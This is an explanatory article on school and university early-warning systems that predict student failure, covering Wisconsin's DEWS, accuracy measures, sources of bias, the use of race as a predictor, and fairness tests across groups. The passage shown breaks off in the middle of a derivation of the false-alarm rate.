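# Early-Warning Systems for Student Failure: Bias, Usability and Effects

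## How early-warning systems predict which students will fail

An early-warning system predicts which students are likely to fail, drop out or graduate late, and reports them to staff. School districts, state education departments, national ministries and universities run such systems. The reports go mostly to teachers, counsellors, principals and university advisers, who are supposed to reach students while there is still time to offer help, such as tutoring, a call home or a change of timetable. Some systems consist of a few rules about absences and grades. Others use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns that tended to precede failure in past students' records and uses them to estimate the risk for current students.

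Early-warning systems predict different outcomes, such as dropping out of high school, taking more than four years to finish it, failing a university course, or chronic absence, which American schools generally define as missing at least 10% of school days. The systems all work in much the same way. They apply a rule or a model to data about a student. A model produces a risk score for the likelihood of the bad outcome, and the system flags students whose scores pass a cut-off as at risk, often with a colour beside their names. A member of staff then decides what, if anything, to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study this whole sequence, not just the prediction. A model may predict well and still leave students no better off, because so much depends on the staff and services that respond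 to the flag.

### From two city studies to common practice

The idea of early-warning systems took hold in the United States in the early 2000s, when politicians of both parties worried about the number of young people without a high school diploma. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 had led schools to collect far more data on their students. Use of the systems grew rapidly after two pilot studies in 2007, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Allensworth and Easton carried out one in Chicago, and Balfanz and colleagues carried out the other in Philadelphia. Both studied low-income public schools whose students were mostly Black and Hispanic, and both found that a few facts already in school files could identify students at high risk of dropping out. Researchers came to call these the ABC indicators: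 attendance, behaviour and coursework.

By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of American public high schools had an early-warning system, according to *Early Warning Systems*, a 2016 U.S. Department of Education brief on a survey of 2,142 schools. The survey covered only high schools, though writers, including Perdomo and colleagues, often quote the figure for all public schools. Large schools were more likely to have a system than small ones (58% versus 48%), perhaps because a principal with 300 students can tell who is missing without one. The department found no difference by poverty, graduation rate or location.

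In June 2025, 62% of US public schools reported using a "universal screening tool" to identify students at risk, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), which reproduces findings from the federal statistics office for schools. This figure is ten points higher than the earlier one, but the two surveys don't establish a ten-point rise because the newer survey also included primary schools and asked a wider question. Its questionnaire, in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Appendix C2 SPP 2024-25* (2025), gives "Early Warning Systems" as one of several names for such a tool. The practice was common in both surveys, and Sparks (2024), in *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost*, puts adoption at "a large majority" of school districts.

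Chronic absence in American schools rose from 15% of students in 2018 to 28% in 2022, and many districts redirected their early-warning systems or bought new ones to address it. In a survey of 190 districts about the 2023–24 school year, reported by the trade publication K-12 Dive, early warning was the most common measure against chronic absence, ahead of home visits and phone calls.

New systems kept appearing in 2026. In July the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, released the Absence Forecast, a free tool that estimates each student's risk of chronic absence before the school year begins. That month Slovakia's education ministry was building a national system. Nearly one pupil in six there leaves school without a leaving exam or a vocational certificate, according to the news channel ta3's *Každý šiesty žiak školu nedokončí. Ministerstvo školstva spúšťa nový systém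 včasného varovania* (2026). Turkey's education ministry started a pilot in 75 schools across 15 provinces, Kalaycı reported on 30 November in *MEB, Okul Terkini Önlemek İçin Erken Uyarı Sistemi Başlattı* (2026). The ministry prepared the pilot with the family ministry and UNICEF, and it tracks attendance in ninth grade, the first year of high school.

### What goes in

Most systems use data that schools would keep anyway. Among the American high schools that had a system in 2014–15, 92% used attendance, 91% course grades, 79% disciplinary incidents and 74% state test scores. Fewer included information about students' lives outside school, such as homelessness (44%), involvement with the criminal justice system (43%) and pregnancy or parenthood (31%). Schools with high poverty or low graduation rates collected this information more often than other schools.

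Universities have different data from schools. They know a student's entry grades, the credits earned so far and the marks in each course. They also have logs from the online platforms where students read course material and hand in work, which record log-ins, clicks, quiz attempts and late assignments. If a student stops opening the course site in the third week, the logs show it before the first exam, much as attendance records show absences in school. A university that predicts who will fail a course this term can also check its predictions within months, while a state that predicts high school graduation from sixth grade has to wait about seven years.

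### Checklists and trained models

The simplest system is a checklist. *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, from the Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard University, describes an attendance checklist that Pasco County, a suburban district near Tampa, Florida, introduced in 2018–19. A student counts as "at risk" after 7 absences and "off track" after 18. The Hechinger Report's *Tracking student data falls short in combating absenteeism at school* describes the same kind of rule in percentages, with yellow for a student who misses more than 4% of the school year and red for one who misses 10% or more. In a 180-day year, those percentages equal about 7 and 18 days.

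With a checklist, anyone can see why a student is red, and the colour can change the day after an absence. Of the high schools with a system in 2014–15, 44% checked the data weekly. But somebody has to choose each limit by hand and decide how to combine them, for example whether a student with 17 absences and good marks is in more danger than one with 5 absences who has failed mathematics. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, Knowles's paper on the design of Wisconsin's system, cites earlier research which found that the indicators in many systems strike a poor balance between catching likely dropouts and avoiding false alarms.

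With a trained model, an algorithm sets the weight of each factor instead of a person. Analysts start with a table of past students whose outcomes they know. Each row holds what the school knew about one student in, say, eighth grade, and the last column records whether the student graduated on time. The algorithm then searches for the combination of the other columns that best predicts the last one.

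A decision tree, a common building block of these systems, sorts students into small groups with similar outcomes through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a student has more than 15 absences or a reading score below the state average. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each built from a different random sample of the students. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Because a model can fit its training data too closely, analysts leave some past students out of that data and check the predictions on them. Once the model predicts their outcomes well enough, the school uses it to make predictions for this year's students.

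An early-warning tool may need little data. To use the Absence Forecast, a district enters a student's monthly absences for the past year, any absences so far this year, grade level and whether the student qualifies for free or reduced-price school lunches, and gets back a risk between 0 and 100%. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism—Before It’s Chronic*, reports that models built separately for Indiana and Rhode Island each did about as well on students from the other state as on students from the state they were built for.

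### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

The best-documented system of this kind is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's Department of Public Instruction launched in 2012. Wisconsin had a high graduation rate, about 90%, but one of the widest gaps between groups in the country. In 2019–20, over 94% of white students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. DEWS was part of the state's attempt to narrow that gap.

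The models used more than 40 facts about each pupil. These included attendance, days of suspension, the number and kind of disciplinary incidents, state reading and mathematics scores, changes of school and whether the pupil had repeated a grade. The models also used gender, race, disability, English-learner status and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches. Other inputs described the pupil's classmates, including their average test scores, their attendance and the share who were not white, so two pupils with identical records could get different scores because they went to different schools. The department's 2015 fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, listed only attendance, discipline, moves and test results. Its later web page, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, mentioned the school and "a combination of student demographic attributes".

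The list doesn't include course grades, although researchers have found that ninth-grade marks are among the best predictors of graduation. The designers used only data that every district already had to send to the state. The department told schools to add current grades themselves.

Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for instance, was trained on the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16, the youngest of whom were due to graduate in spring 2020. Any model that predicts this far ahead has to be trained on children at least five years older than the ones it scores, so it can't account for anything that has changed in between. The inputs could also be out of date. Wisconsin cancelled its state tests in spring 2020, so the department scored the eighth-graders of 2020–21 using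 their sixth-grade test results.

DEWS gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating within four years of entering high school, so a low score meant a high risk. The department set the cut-off at 78.5 to put a reasonable number of pupils in each risk category, but schools could choose another. Each score also had a margin of error, which Perdomo and colleagues found to be about 3 points for nearly all pupils. A pupil was high-risk (red) if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk (green) if the score minus the margin was above it, and moderate-risk (yellow) otherwise. In practice, red meant a score below about 75.5, green a score above about 81.5, and yellow a score in between. About 11% of pupils were rated red each year and 6% yellow.

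The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) describes how schools received a list of their pupils twice a year, with a colour beside each name. The first list, at the start of the school year, was provisional, and the department replaced it once the previous year's final data came in. Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, discipline, moves and test results. The first three followed simple rules. Up to 12 days absent was low risk, 12.5 to 20 was moderate and more than 20 was high. One change of school in a year was moderate risk and two changes were high risk, while three days of suspension was enough for a high discipline rating. These ratings could help a counsellor understand why a pupil was red, but they were separate from the model and could differ from its prediction. The department compared the warning to a car's "check engine" light, a reason to take a closer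 look. Some pupils had too little data for a score, and the department warned schools not to treat the blank as a good sign.

Perdomo and colleagues report that DEWS covered grades 5 to 8, while the department's pages list grades 6 to 9. The ranges most likely differ because one counts the year the data came from and the other counts the year schools received the score. Each score was based on the previous year's data, so the score a high school saw for an arriving ninth grader came from the pupil's eighth-grade record.

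DEWS no longer runs. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told school districts in a letter that it would "pause" the system and withdraw the data, starting on 12 October 2023, while it considered tools that better met schools' needs. Its website still carried the same notice in August 2026.

### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 pupils

DEWS ran long enough for Perdomo and colleagues to compare its predictions with what happened to about 215,000 eighth-graders, whom they followed to the end of high school. Nearly 97% of the green group graduated on time, as did 83% of the yellow group and just under 70% of the red group. The following picture applies those rates to 1,000 pupils, rounded to whole people.

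| Colour | Graduated on time | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 77 | 33 | 110 |
| Yellow | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Green | 805 | 25 | 830 |
| All | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is how common the bad outcome is in a group, here 68 in 1,000, or about 7%. (Wisconsin's overall graduation rate implies something nearer 10%. Rounding accounts for only part of the difference.)

Suppose a school flags only students rated red. **Precision** is the share of flagged students who have the bad outcome. Of the school's 110 flagged students, 33 do not graduate on time, so precision is 30%. The other 77 are counted as false alarms, meaning flagged students who would have succeeded anyway. A few of them may have graduated because being flagged got them help, but the measured effect of DEWS on graduation is small and uncertain, so the example counts them all. **Recall** is the share of students with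 the bad outcome who were flagged, which is 33 out of 68, or 49%. The other 35 are missed students, 25 of whom were rated green.

People often confuse the **false-alarm rate** with precision, but the two have different denominators. The false-alarm rate is the share of students who graduated on time that the system had flagged, which here is 77 of 932, or 8%. Yet seven in ten flagged students graduated on time, because graduates outnumber non-graduates by almost fourteen to one, so 8% of the graduates is more students than half of the non-graduates. In a school where 30% of students failed to graduate on time, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 72%.

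A school could also count yellow as a flag, which would identify more of the pupils in trouble but make the list longer.

| Measure | Red only | Red and yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils flagged | 110 | 170 |
| Precision | 30% | 25% |
| Recall | 49% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 14% |
| Missed students | 35 | 25 |

According to the 2015 fact sheet, DEWS would identify "over 6 in 10" of the students who would drop out or graduate late. In the example, it reaches that level only if students labeled yellow are also counted.

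Accuracy, the percentage of predictions that turn out correct, is the least useful measure when the outcome is rare, though it is the one developers most like to quote. With red as the flag, DEWS would classify 888 of the 1,000 pupils correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would classify 932 correctly. The developers of the Absence Forecast report that it was correct 88 to 92% of the time. About 19% of American students were chronically absent in 2023–24, so a forecast that nobody would be chronically absent would have been correct for 81% of students nationally. The tool appears to beat that, but by less than the reported accuracy implies, and the figure does not show how its errors divide between false alarms and missed students.

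**Calibration** means that predicted rates match observed rates, so about 20% of students given a 20% risk should have the bad outcome. The department explained its scores this way, telling schools that a pupil with a score of 60 resembled past pupils who had graduated on time 60% of the time. But Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS scores consistently understated the chance of graduating, more so for white pupils than for others. They regard the fault as mostly harmless, because pupils with higher scores did graduate more often and schools used the scores to rank pupils. That reasoning holds for ranking, but a counsellor or parent who read the score literally would have thought the pupil's prospects worse than they were.

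The **AUC**, or "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks students by risk. It is the chance that the model ranks a random student who fails as riskier than a random student who succeeds; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Two points on it in the example are 49% recall at an 8% false-alarm rate and 63% recall at 14%. Knowles estimated an early AUC of 0.86 for DEWS. On the students it later scored, the AUC was 0.80, so it would correctly order a future graduate and a future non-graduate four times out of five. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off or the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models but also means that a counsellor with 110 red names cannot use it to work out how many are false alarms.

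## How bias enters through the data and the outcome predicted

Precision, recall and AUC all compare predictions with the outcomes in students' records. If those records are misleading, a model can score well on all three and still direct help to the wrong students. Suppose a school suspends Black students for behaviour that it overlooks in white students, and a model is trained to predict suspensions. The model gives Black students higher risk scores, and these predictions count as correct because the school continues to suspend them for that behaviour.

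*Algorithmic Bias in Education* (Baker and Hawn, 2021) reviews the research on such problems and uses "algorithmic bias" for a model that performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another. The suspension model might not count as biased under this definition, because its predictions could match the record equally well for both groups. For this reason, Baker and Hawn worry more about bias in the outcome than about bias in the inputs. An analyst can drop a bad input, but has nothing to check the model against if the outcome is wrong.

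### What counts as failure

Developers have to reduce what happens to a student to an outcome a model can predict, usually a yes or a no. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, built models for one of the largest public universities in the United States. They counted students as dropouts if they did not return in the autumn after first enrolling. Under this definition, a student who left after failing most courses, one who moved to a university nearer home, and one who had good marks but could not pay the fees would all count as dropouts. The first might need tutoring and the third would need money, but the second would need no help. A model trained on that outcome produces a single risk score covering all of these situations.

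The definition of the outcome determines how slow students are counted. A public dataset on dropout from a Portuguese polytechnic covers 4,424 students, 794 of whom were still enrolled when the records ended. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, removed those 794 and predicted whether the rest graduated or dropped out. Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support*, used all 4,424 and predicted dropout or no dropout, which groups slow students with graduates. Wisconsin's DEWS predicted graduation within four years, so slow students counted as failures.

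The word "dropout" also means different things in different settings. Zheng and colleagues point out that in a free online course, it can describe someone who never started or who left after learning what they came for. A university that borrowed a model from such courses would be predicting something other than students abandoning a degree.

Even a well-defined outcome may not show who needs help. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two invented students, based on fieldwork at a public college in Ontario, Canada, and on patterns in its records. One is a 19-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college. The system flags her largely because of her postcode, funding source and family background, but she is managing well. The other is an international student in his first semester who is struggling with coursework in his third language.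 The model rates him as likely to succeed because international students at the college have usually finished their programmes. No adviser hears of him until he fails to register for the winter term.

In the college's data, international students consistently had the highest predicted success rates. Those predictions could be accurate and still miss students who need help, since a student can struggle badly and finish anyway. A high risk of leaving also does not mean that the available help would make a difference, which matters when a college can help only a few students.

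### Records that adults create

School records reflect how staff respond to students as well as how students behave. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) cites research on schools that discipline students from different groups differently for the same behaviour. If two students shove someone in a corridor, one might get a talking-to and the other three days of suspension, which in Wisconsin was enough for a high-risk discipline rating.

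The suspension may really have raised the second pupil's risk of not graduating, because it meant missed lessons. If so, the prediction is sound, but the discipline rating is a misleading explanation for it. A counsellor who sees the rating will probably look for something wrong with the pupil, when part of the cause is the school's decision to suspend them. Baker and colleagues warn that a school leader may conclude that misbehaving students are simply more likely to drop out, and leave the unequal punishments in place.

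Grades raise a similar problem. In 2013 a research team reported that adding a demographic variable, which its paper did not name, improved its predictions of course grades. According to Baker and colleagues, when the audience asked what the variable was, the presenters said it was race. Among students with identical assignment marks and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged racial group had received lower course grades. Baker and colleagues regard this as a clear case of a model reproducing instructors' bias. The episode does not prove that the marking was unfair, because an exam that counted towards the final grade but was missing from the model could have produced the same gap. But if the marking was unfair, the model became more accurate by reproducing that unfairness, and a warning to the instructors about "at-risk" students would have gone to the people whose marking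 had lowered those students' grades.

Computer logs also record circumstances along with effort, although they look more neutral because no teacher decides what goes into them. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) examined students in a large public dataset from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, who were still enrolled 30 days into a course. Those who submitted work early tended to get better final results, even after adjustment for their backgrounds. This could be because they were better prepared, or because other students had jobs or poor internet access, which can both delay an assignment and lower the final result. The log doesn't distinguish a student who works nights and shares a laptop from one who hasn't done the reading. According to the study, its results do not justify labelling students automatically.

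A student who falls behind on fees may take on extra shifts and then get worse marks. A model that uses both the unpaid fees and the marks may attribute most of the risk to the marks, because they come later and are closer to the outcome, and an adviser who relies on it will offer tutoring rather than financial help. Zheng and colleagues therefore left out first- and second-semester results when they estimated how unpaid fees, debt and scholarships related to dropout.

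Some groups of students also appear rarely in the data. Baker and Hawn describe a model of college graduation whose developers had data on more than 14,000 students, of whom only 44 were Indigenous. The model's performance for those 44 was very unstable. When a group is this small, the algorithm has few examples from which to find a pattern, and the analysts have few on which to check it. An accuracy of 80% measured on 44 students has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with less than one point for 14,000 students. Baker and Hawn suggest that universities pool their data on small groups.

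Even a large group can have few students with one of the outcomes. Inside Higher Ed, reporting on a study of more than 15,000 Americans followed from high school, mentions this as one possible reason that predictions were less accurate for racially minoritised students. If few of them finished degrees in the period the data cover, a model has few examples from which to learn to recognise those who will. Other possible reasons in the article are errors in these students' data and missing variables that would have predicted their success.

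### When past help hides risk

A student's recorded outcome reflects any help the student received. Liu and colleagues stress that the data used to build a new model contain past decisions as well as past outcomes. A student who graduated because a counsellor helped appears in the data as a graduate, just like a student who was never at risk of failing.

Suppose 100 ninth-grade students each miss 20 days of school, and that without help 50 of them would not graduate. A counsellor calls every family and arranges transport and tutoring, and 20 of those 50 graduate. The records show that 30 of the 100 did not graduate, so a model trained on them will give the next student with 20 absences a risk of 30%. If the school's cut-off is 40%, the system won't flag that student and the family may not get a call, although the risk without help is still 50%.

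The better the help works, the more this error distorts the next model. The measured effect of DEWS on graduation was small, so its flags can't have changed Wisconsin's later training data very much. But if a school cancelled an effective programme because the risk seemed to have gone, it would find out too late that its students still needed the help.

A record of who received what help would let analysts look for the problem, but the types of data that Yu and colleagues list for their models do not include tutoring or advising. Adding such a record as another input can cause the opposite error. Schools usually tutor students who are already struggling, so tutored students may fail more often, and a model may then predict a higher risk of failure for students who receive tutoring.

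### New students and other schools

A model's predictions rest on the assumption that the students it scores resemble those in its training data. International enrolment in Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and in 2024 the federal government capped student visas. International students from different periods may differ in preparation, money and reasons for coming.

Ma and Zhang tested how well models predict outcomes for groups not used in training. They first tested a model on each of seven public education datasets in the usual way, using a random fifth of the records. With a random split, students from the same school or course appear in both the training and test data. For the six datasets that identified such groups, they then trained the model on all the groups but one and tested it on the group left out.

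The table gives results for their simplest model as R², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and negative for one that does worse.

| Data | Records | Group left out | R², random split | R², group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | 32,593 | Run of a course | 0.47 | 0.41 |
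| Portuguese polytechnic | 3,630 | Degree programme | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Online learning platform | 480 | Subject | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Entrance exam | 666 | Education board | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Portuguese secondary schools | 649 | School | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| University course grades | 145 | Course | 0.04 | −8.79 |

Half of the models kept most of their predictive power and the other half lost all of it. The failures came from small datasets, and other types of model did better on the entrance-exam data. Only the secondary-school data tested whether a model built at one school works at another, and every type of model failed that test. The Absence Forecast may have transferred better between Indiana and Rhode Island because it relies mainly on past absences, which mean much the same thing in both states.

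The studies in Baker and Hawn's review mostly suggest that models are less accurate for students unlike those they were trained on. A model of test scores trained on American students was highly accurate in other rich countries but less accurate in poorer ones. Models trained on students without a close relative in the armed forces were moderately less accurate for students with one, and vice versa. Comparisons of urban and rural students gave conflicting results.

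Schools that buy a system face this problem without the data to examine it. Liu and colleagues warn that schools often can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figures, which may come from a different population. EAB, an American company that sells the advising software Navigate, trains its models on each client university's own records. According to the reporter Todd Feathers, the training data cover two to ten or more years of student outcomes. This avoids relying on data from another university's students, but longer records include students who have less in common with the current ones.

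### Race as a "high impact predictor"

Reporting on Navigate, software used by more than 500 institutions, also brought a long-running academic dispute to public attention. In 2021 Feathers reported that major American universities were using race, among other variables, to predict which students would drop out. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) summarises the findings and what the universities did next. Nearly all the universities The Markup examined included race in their models, and several listed it as a "high impact predictor". At the four that supplied data on scores, the software rated Black students as high-risk at two to four times the rate of white students.

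The score estimated a student's risk of dropping out if they stayed in their chosen major. A function called Major Explorer showed advisers how the risk might fall if the student switched to another subject. Experts told The Markup that this design, combined with the unequal scores, would probably lead advisers to steer Black students out of science and mathematics. Advisers had rarely received training in what the scores meant. The score data do not show how many students changed majors as a result.

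Administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M, had not known that race was in the model. Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. The University of Houston changed nothing. EAB replied that its clients disagreed about the value of demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them.

The gap in scores does not show how much of it came from using race directly. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America, who has written a guide to these systems for universities, doubted that removing race would solve the problem. A student's postcode, high school and family income can together indicate race quite well. A variable that carries information about another is called a **proxy**.

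Proxies are hard to remove because many useful predictors partly reflect a student's background. A homeless student is more likely to miss school, so attendance partly reflects housing. But absence also matters in itself, and a school can do something about it. If developers removed every variable that differs between groups, they would have few predictors left. A postcode is easier to give up, since it mostly stands in for other things.

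### The case for and against protected attributes

The law limits unequal treatment based on **protected attributes**, which are characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Researchers often extend the term to low income and to being the first in one's family to attend college, as Yu and colleagues do.

The best reason to include these attributes is that the same fact can mean different things for different students. At the school that suspends Black pupils for minor offences, a suspension is a weaker sign of trouble for a Black pupil than for a white one. A model without race has to give both suspensions the same weight, so it may overstate the Black pupil's risk. Including race lets the model correct for this. The smaller the group, the more a common model will reflect everyone else's pattern and the more a separate adjustment could help. But the algorithm needs enough students in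 the group to estimate that adjustment, and 44 is probably too few.

That argument holds only if the outcome is fair. If the outcome is biased, as the 2013 course grades may have been, adding race helps the model reproduce that bias. In real school data, the inputs and the outcome are often both biased. Unfair suspensions, for example, distort the inputs and also affect who graduates, because they keep pupils out of lessons.

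Baker and colleagues also object to using race as a predictor on practical grounds. A warning should give staff something they can act on in time. An adviser can respond to absences or late assignments but can't change a student's race. If race and absence are correlated, an algorithm may give race some of the weight it would otherwise give absence, which makes the explanation less useful to the adviser. Race also stays the same when a student's prospects improve. If a school's programme for Black boys raises their attendance and grades, a model that uses race will still count part of the old risk against them. And an instructor who already expects less of some students may take the score as confirmation.

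Researchers describe several reasons students might object to these systems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the argument that it is unethical to mark students as at risk from their first day because of the group they belong to. Students who reached university despite greater obstacles may be more likely to succeed. McConvey and colleagues imagine a 19-year-old student taking the flag to mean that the college has decided she does not belong. *Lost in Translation* (2022), an interview study with researchers who work on machine learning in education, suggests that students may be uncomfortable with any use of their data to predict risk. These concerns come from researchers, not from a survey of students.

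### A test with and without them

Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training pairs of models on students who entered the university before autumn 2018. They tested the models on students who entered that autumn, 14,275 on campus and 6,939 in fully online degrees. One model in each pair used 58 variables, including first-term grades, courses taken, high school marks and four protected attributes: sex, underrepresented minority status, first-generation student status and high financial need. The other model left out those four attributes. The researchers set each cut-off so that the share of students flagged matched the dropout rate of earlier years.

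| Measure | Online, with | Online, without | Campus, with | Campus, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Recall | 67.3% | 67.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 17.6% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Leaving the attributes out did not noticeably change the gaps between groups either.

The researchers tested two possible explanations. First, they tried to predict dropout from the four attributes alone and found that the attributes explained almost none of it. Then they tried to predict each attribute from the other variables, to see whether those variables were acting as proxies. Only sex was predictable to any real extent. This result doesn't contradict Palmer, because the variables they list include neither postcode nor the name of the high school, two of the proxies she had in mind.

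The attributes did slightly change the models' ranking of students by risk. On campus, first-generation students moved down the list by an average of 62 places out of 14,275, while other students moved up by 27. Presumably, among students with similar grades and courses, first-generation students had been a little less likely to drop out. Yu and colleagues consider the shift a small gain in fairness because it lowers the risk scores of a group with a higher dropout rate, and they recommend keeping the attributes. They also argue that leaving them out could amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves existing inequality.

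Moving down the list helps first-generation students if being flagged leads to stigma or advice to switch majors, but hurts them if being flagged leads to tutoring or a grant.

Studies disagree about whether demographic variables make predictions more accurate. Baker and colleagues cite two in which these variables improved predictions, one in which they made predictions substantially worse, and one from 2022 in which they made no difference. They suggest that how much other information is available may explain some of the disagreement. Before a student's first term, a university knows little besides the student's background and school results, but by the end of the term, grades may make background redundant. McConvey and colleagues point to Wisconsin, where models based on pupils' communities, which did not explicitly use race or gender, performed as well as models based on individual pupils.

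Baker and colleagues conclude that developers should generally keep demographic variables out of the predictions and use them to check whether a model works equally well for each group. BrightBytes and Infinite Campus, which sell prediction systems to American schools, follow that approach, but PowerSchool's system has used demographic variables as predictors. On present evidence, the case for leaving them out is stronger when a model already has good data on grades and attendance, because including them seems to add little and makes the warning harder to act on.

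### Alerts based on behaviour alone

Nottingham Trent University in England went further with a dashboard that rates students' engagement solely from their interactions with university resources, as Foster explains in *Can learning analytics warn us early on mental health?*. TASO, a British centre that evaluates university programmes, lists the sources: log-ins to the online course platform, attendance, submitted work, use of online resources, library loans and entry to buildings. If a first-year student shows no activity in any of these for 10 consecutive days in term time, the system issues a "no-engagement" alert. For students in later years, the limit is 14 days.

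Foster and Siddle (2019), in *The effectiveness of learning analytics for identifying at-risk students in higher education*, found that these alerts were more efficient than demographic data at identifying students who would not progress to the next year or would not attain good results. Both worked at the university, and Foster had led the development of its system.

Disadvantaged students also had alerts more often, although the system had no information about their background. The odds of an alert were on average 43% higher for "widening participation" students, the British term for those from groups underrepresented in higher education. If 10% of other students had an alert, for example, about 14% of widening participation students would have one. Foster and Siddle see this as a way to direct more support to disadvantaged students without selecting them by background.

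The comparison favours the alerts because it ignores timing. A university knows a student's background on the first day, but an alert requires at least ten days of inactivity, and by then some students may have decided to leave. Behaviour can also be a proxy for background, since a student who commutes and has a job will probably enter fewer buildings and borrow fewer books than one who lives on campus. The ten-day rule reduces this problem because a single log-in prevents an alert, but it also misses students who log in regularly without understanding the material.

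### Groups that researchers have hardly studied

Most of the evidence on bias concerns race, sex and nationality, and Baker and Hawn found large gaps even in that research. Only one study in their review examined Indigenous students, and it included 44 of them. They knew of no studies on transgender or non-binary students. They found at least two on disability, only one of which concerned predictions of course results, and one on military families. Nobody had studied religious minorities or the children of migrant workers, whose records may have gaps because they change schools often.

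Broad categories can also hide differences. Researchers usually treat Asian Americans as one group, although Japanese American and Cambodian American students may have very different experiences of school. Almost all the studies came from researchers in the United States, so they offer little guidance on groups such as Travellers in Britain or Kurdish families in Scandinavia. In a later chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee still found that the international evidence focused on gender and race.

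They also recommend that privacy rules allow researchers and developers to look for bias. A university that deletes race or disability from its files, and not just from its model, can no longer check whether the model works less well for some of these groups of students.

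## What audits have found about errors across groups

An audit compares each student's score or flag with what later happened to them, separately for each group. Different ways of making this comparison can lead to different conclusions about which group a system harms. Journalists found that Wisconsin's DEWS was wrong more often when it predicted that Black and Hispanic students would not graduate on time. Academics who studied the same system found that it could send help to white students ahead of non-white students who were just as likely not to graduate on time.

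### Ways to compare groups

Most of the tests sort a group's students into four kinds: those who were flagged and had the bad outcome (caught, C), those who had it without being flagged (missed, M), those who were flagged but succeeded (false alarms, A), and those who succeeded without a flag (the rest, R). A system passes a test if its quantity in the table is the same for every group.

| Test | What has to be equal | Formula |
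|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | Share of all students flagged | (C + A) / (C + M + A + R) |
| Equal false-alarm rates | Share of successful students flagged | A / (A + R) |
| Equal missed-student rates | Share of students with the bad outcome who had no flag | M / (C + M) |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged students with the bad outcome | C / (C + A) |
| Equal calibration | Share with the bad outcome among students with the same score | Bad outcomes at score s / all students at score s |

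Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a system to flag the same share of each group. It is the only one of these tests that doesn't use students' actual outcomes, so a school could pass it by flagging a randomly chosen tenth of each group. If one group fails more often, an accurate system will usually flag a larger share of that group and so won't pass.

The false-alarm rate is measured among students who did not fail, and the missed-student rate among those who did. A system meets the fairness standard researchers call "equalised odds" if both rates are the same across groups. Precision and calibration start from the prediction, as a counsellor has to. Checking calibration means comparing, for example, how often students with a 40% risk score fail in each group.

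The term "false positive" can mislead because its meaning depends on what a paper predicts. It is a false alarm in a paper that predicts dropout, but in a paper that predicts graduation, it is a student who was expected to graduate and didn't.

*ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) describes two alternatives to comparing groups. One requires similar students to get similar predictions, and the other tests whether a student's prediction would change if the student's race or sex were different. Most recent research on education data compares groups, partly because doing so requires no judgement about which students are similar and no theory of what race causes.

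### Why the tests conflict

In Wisconsin, about 25% of Black students and 6% of white students do not graduate on time, which shows the difficulty. Suppose a system had a precision of 30% and a recall of 50% in two groups with those rates. A flag would be equally reliable in both, and the system would catch the same share of the students who would not graduate on time. For 1,000 students in each group, the numbers would be as follows.

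| | Base rate 25% | Base rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the bad outcome | 250 | 60 |
| Of these, caught | 125 | 30 |
| All flagged students | 417 | 100 |
| False alarms | 292 | 70 |
| Students who succeed | 750 | 940 |
| False-alarm rate | 39% | 7% |

Among students who go on to graduate, those in the first group are five times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Overall, the system flags 42% of the first group and 10% of the second.

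The reason is arithmetic. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and p for precision. The system catches a share r × b of the whole group, and for each student it catches it raises (1 − p)/p false alarms, which is 70/30 or about 2.3 in the example. Dividing the false alarms by the share of students who succeed, 1 − b, gives

false-alarm rate = b / (1 − b) × r × (1 − p) / p.

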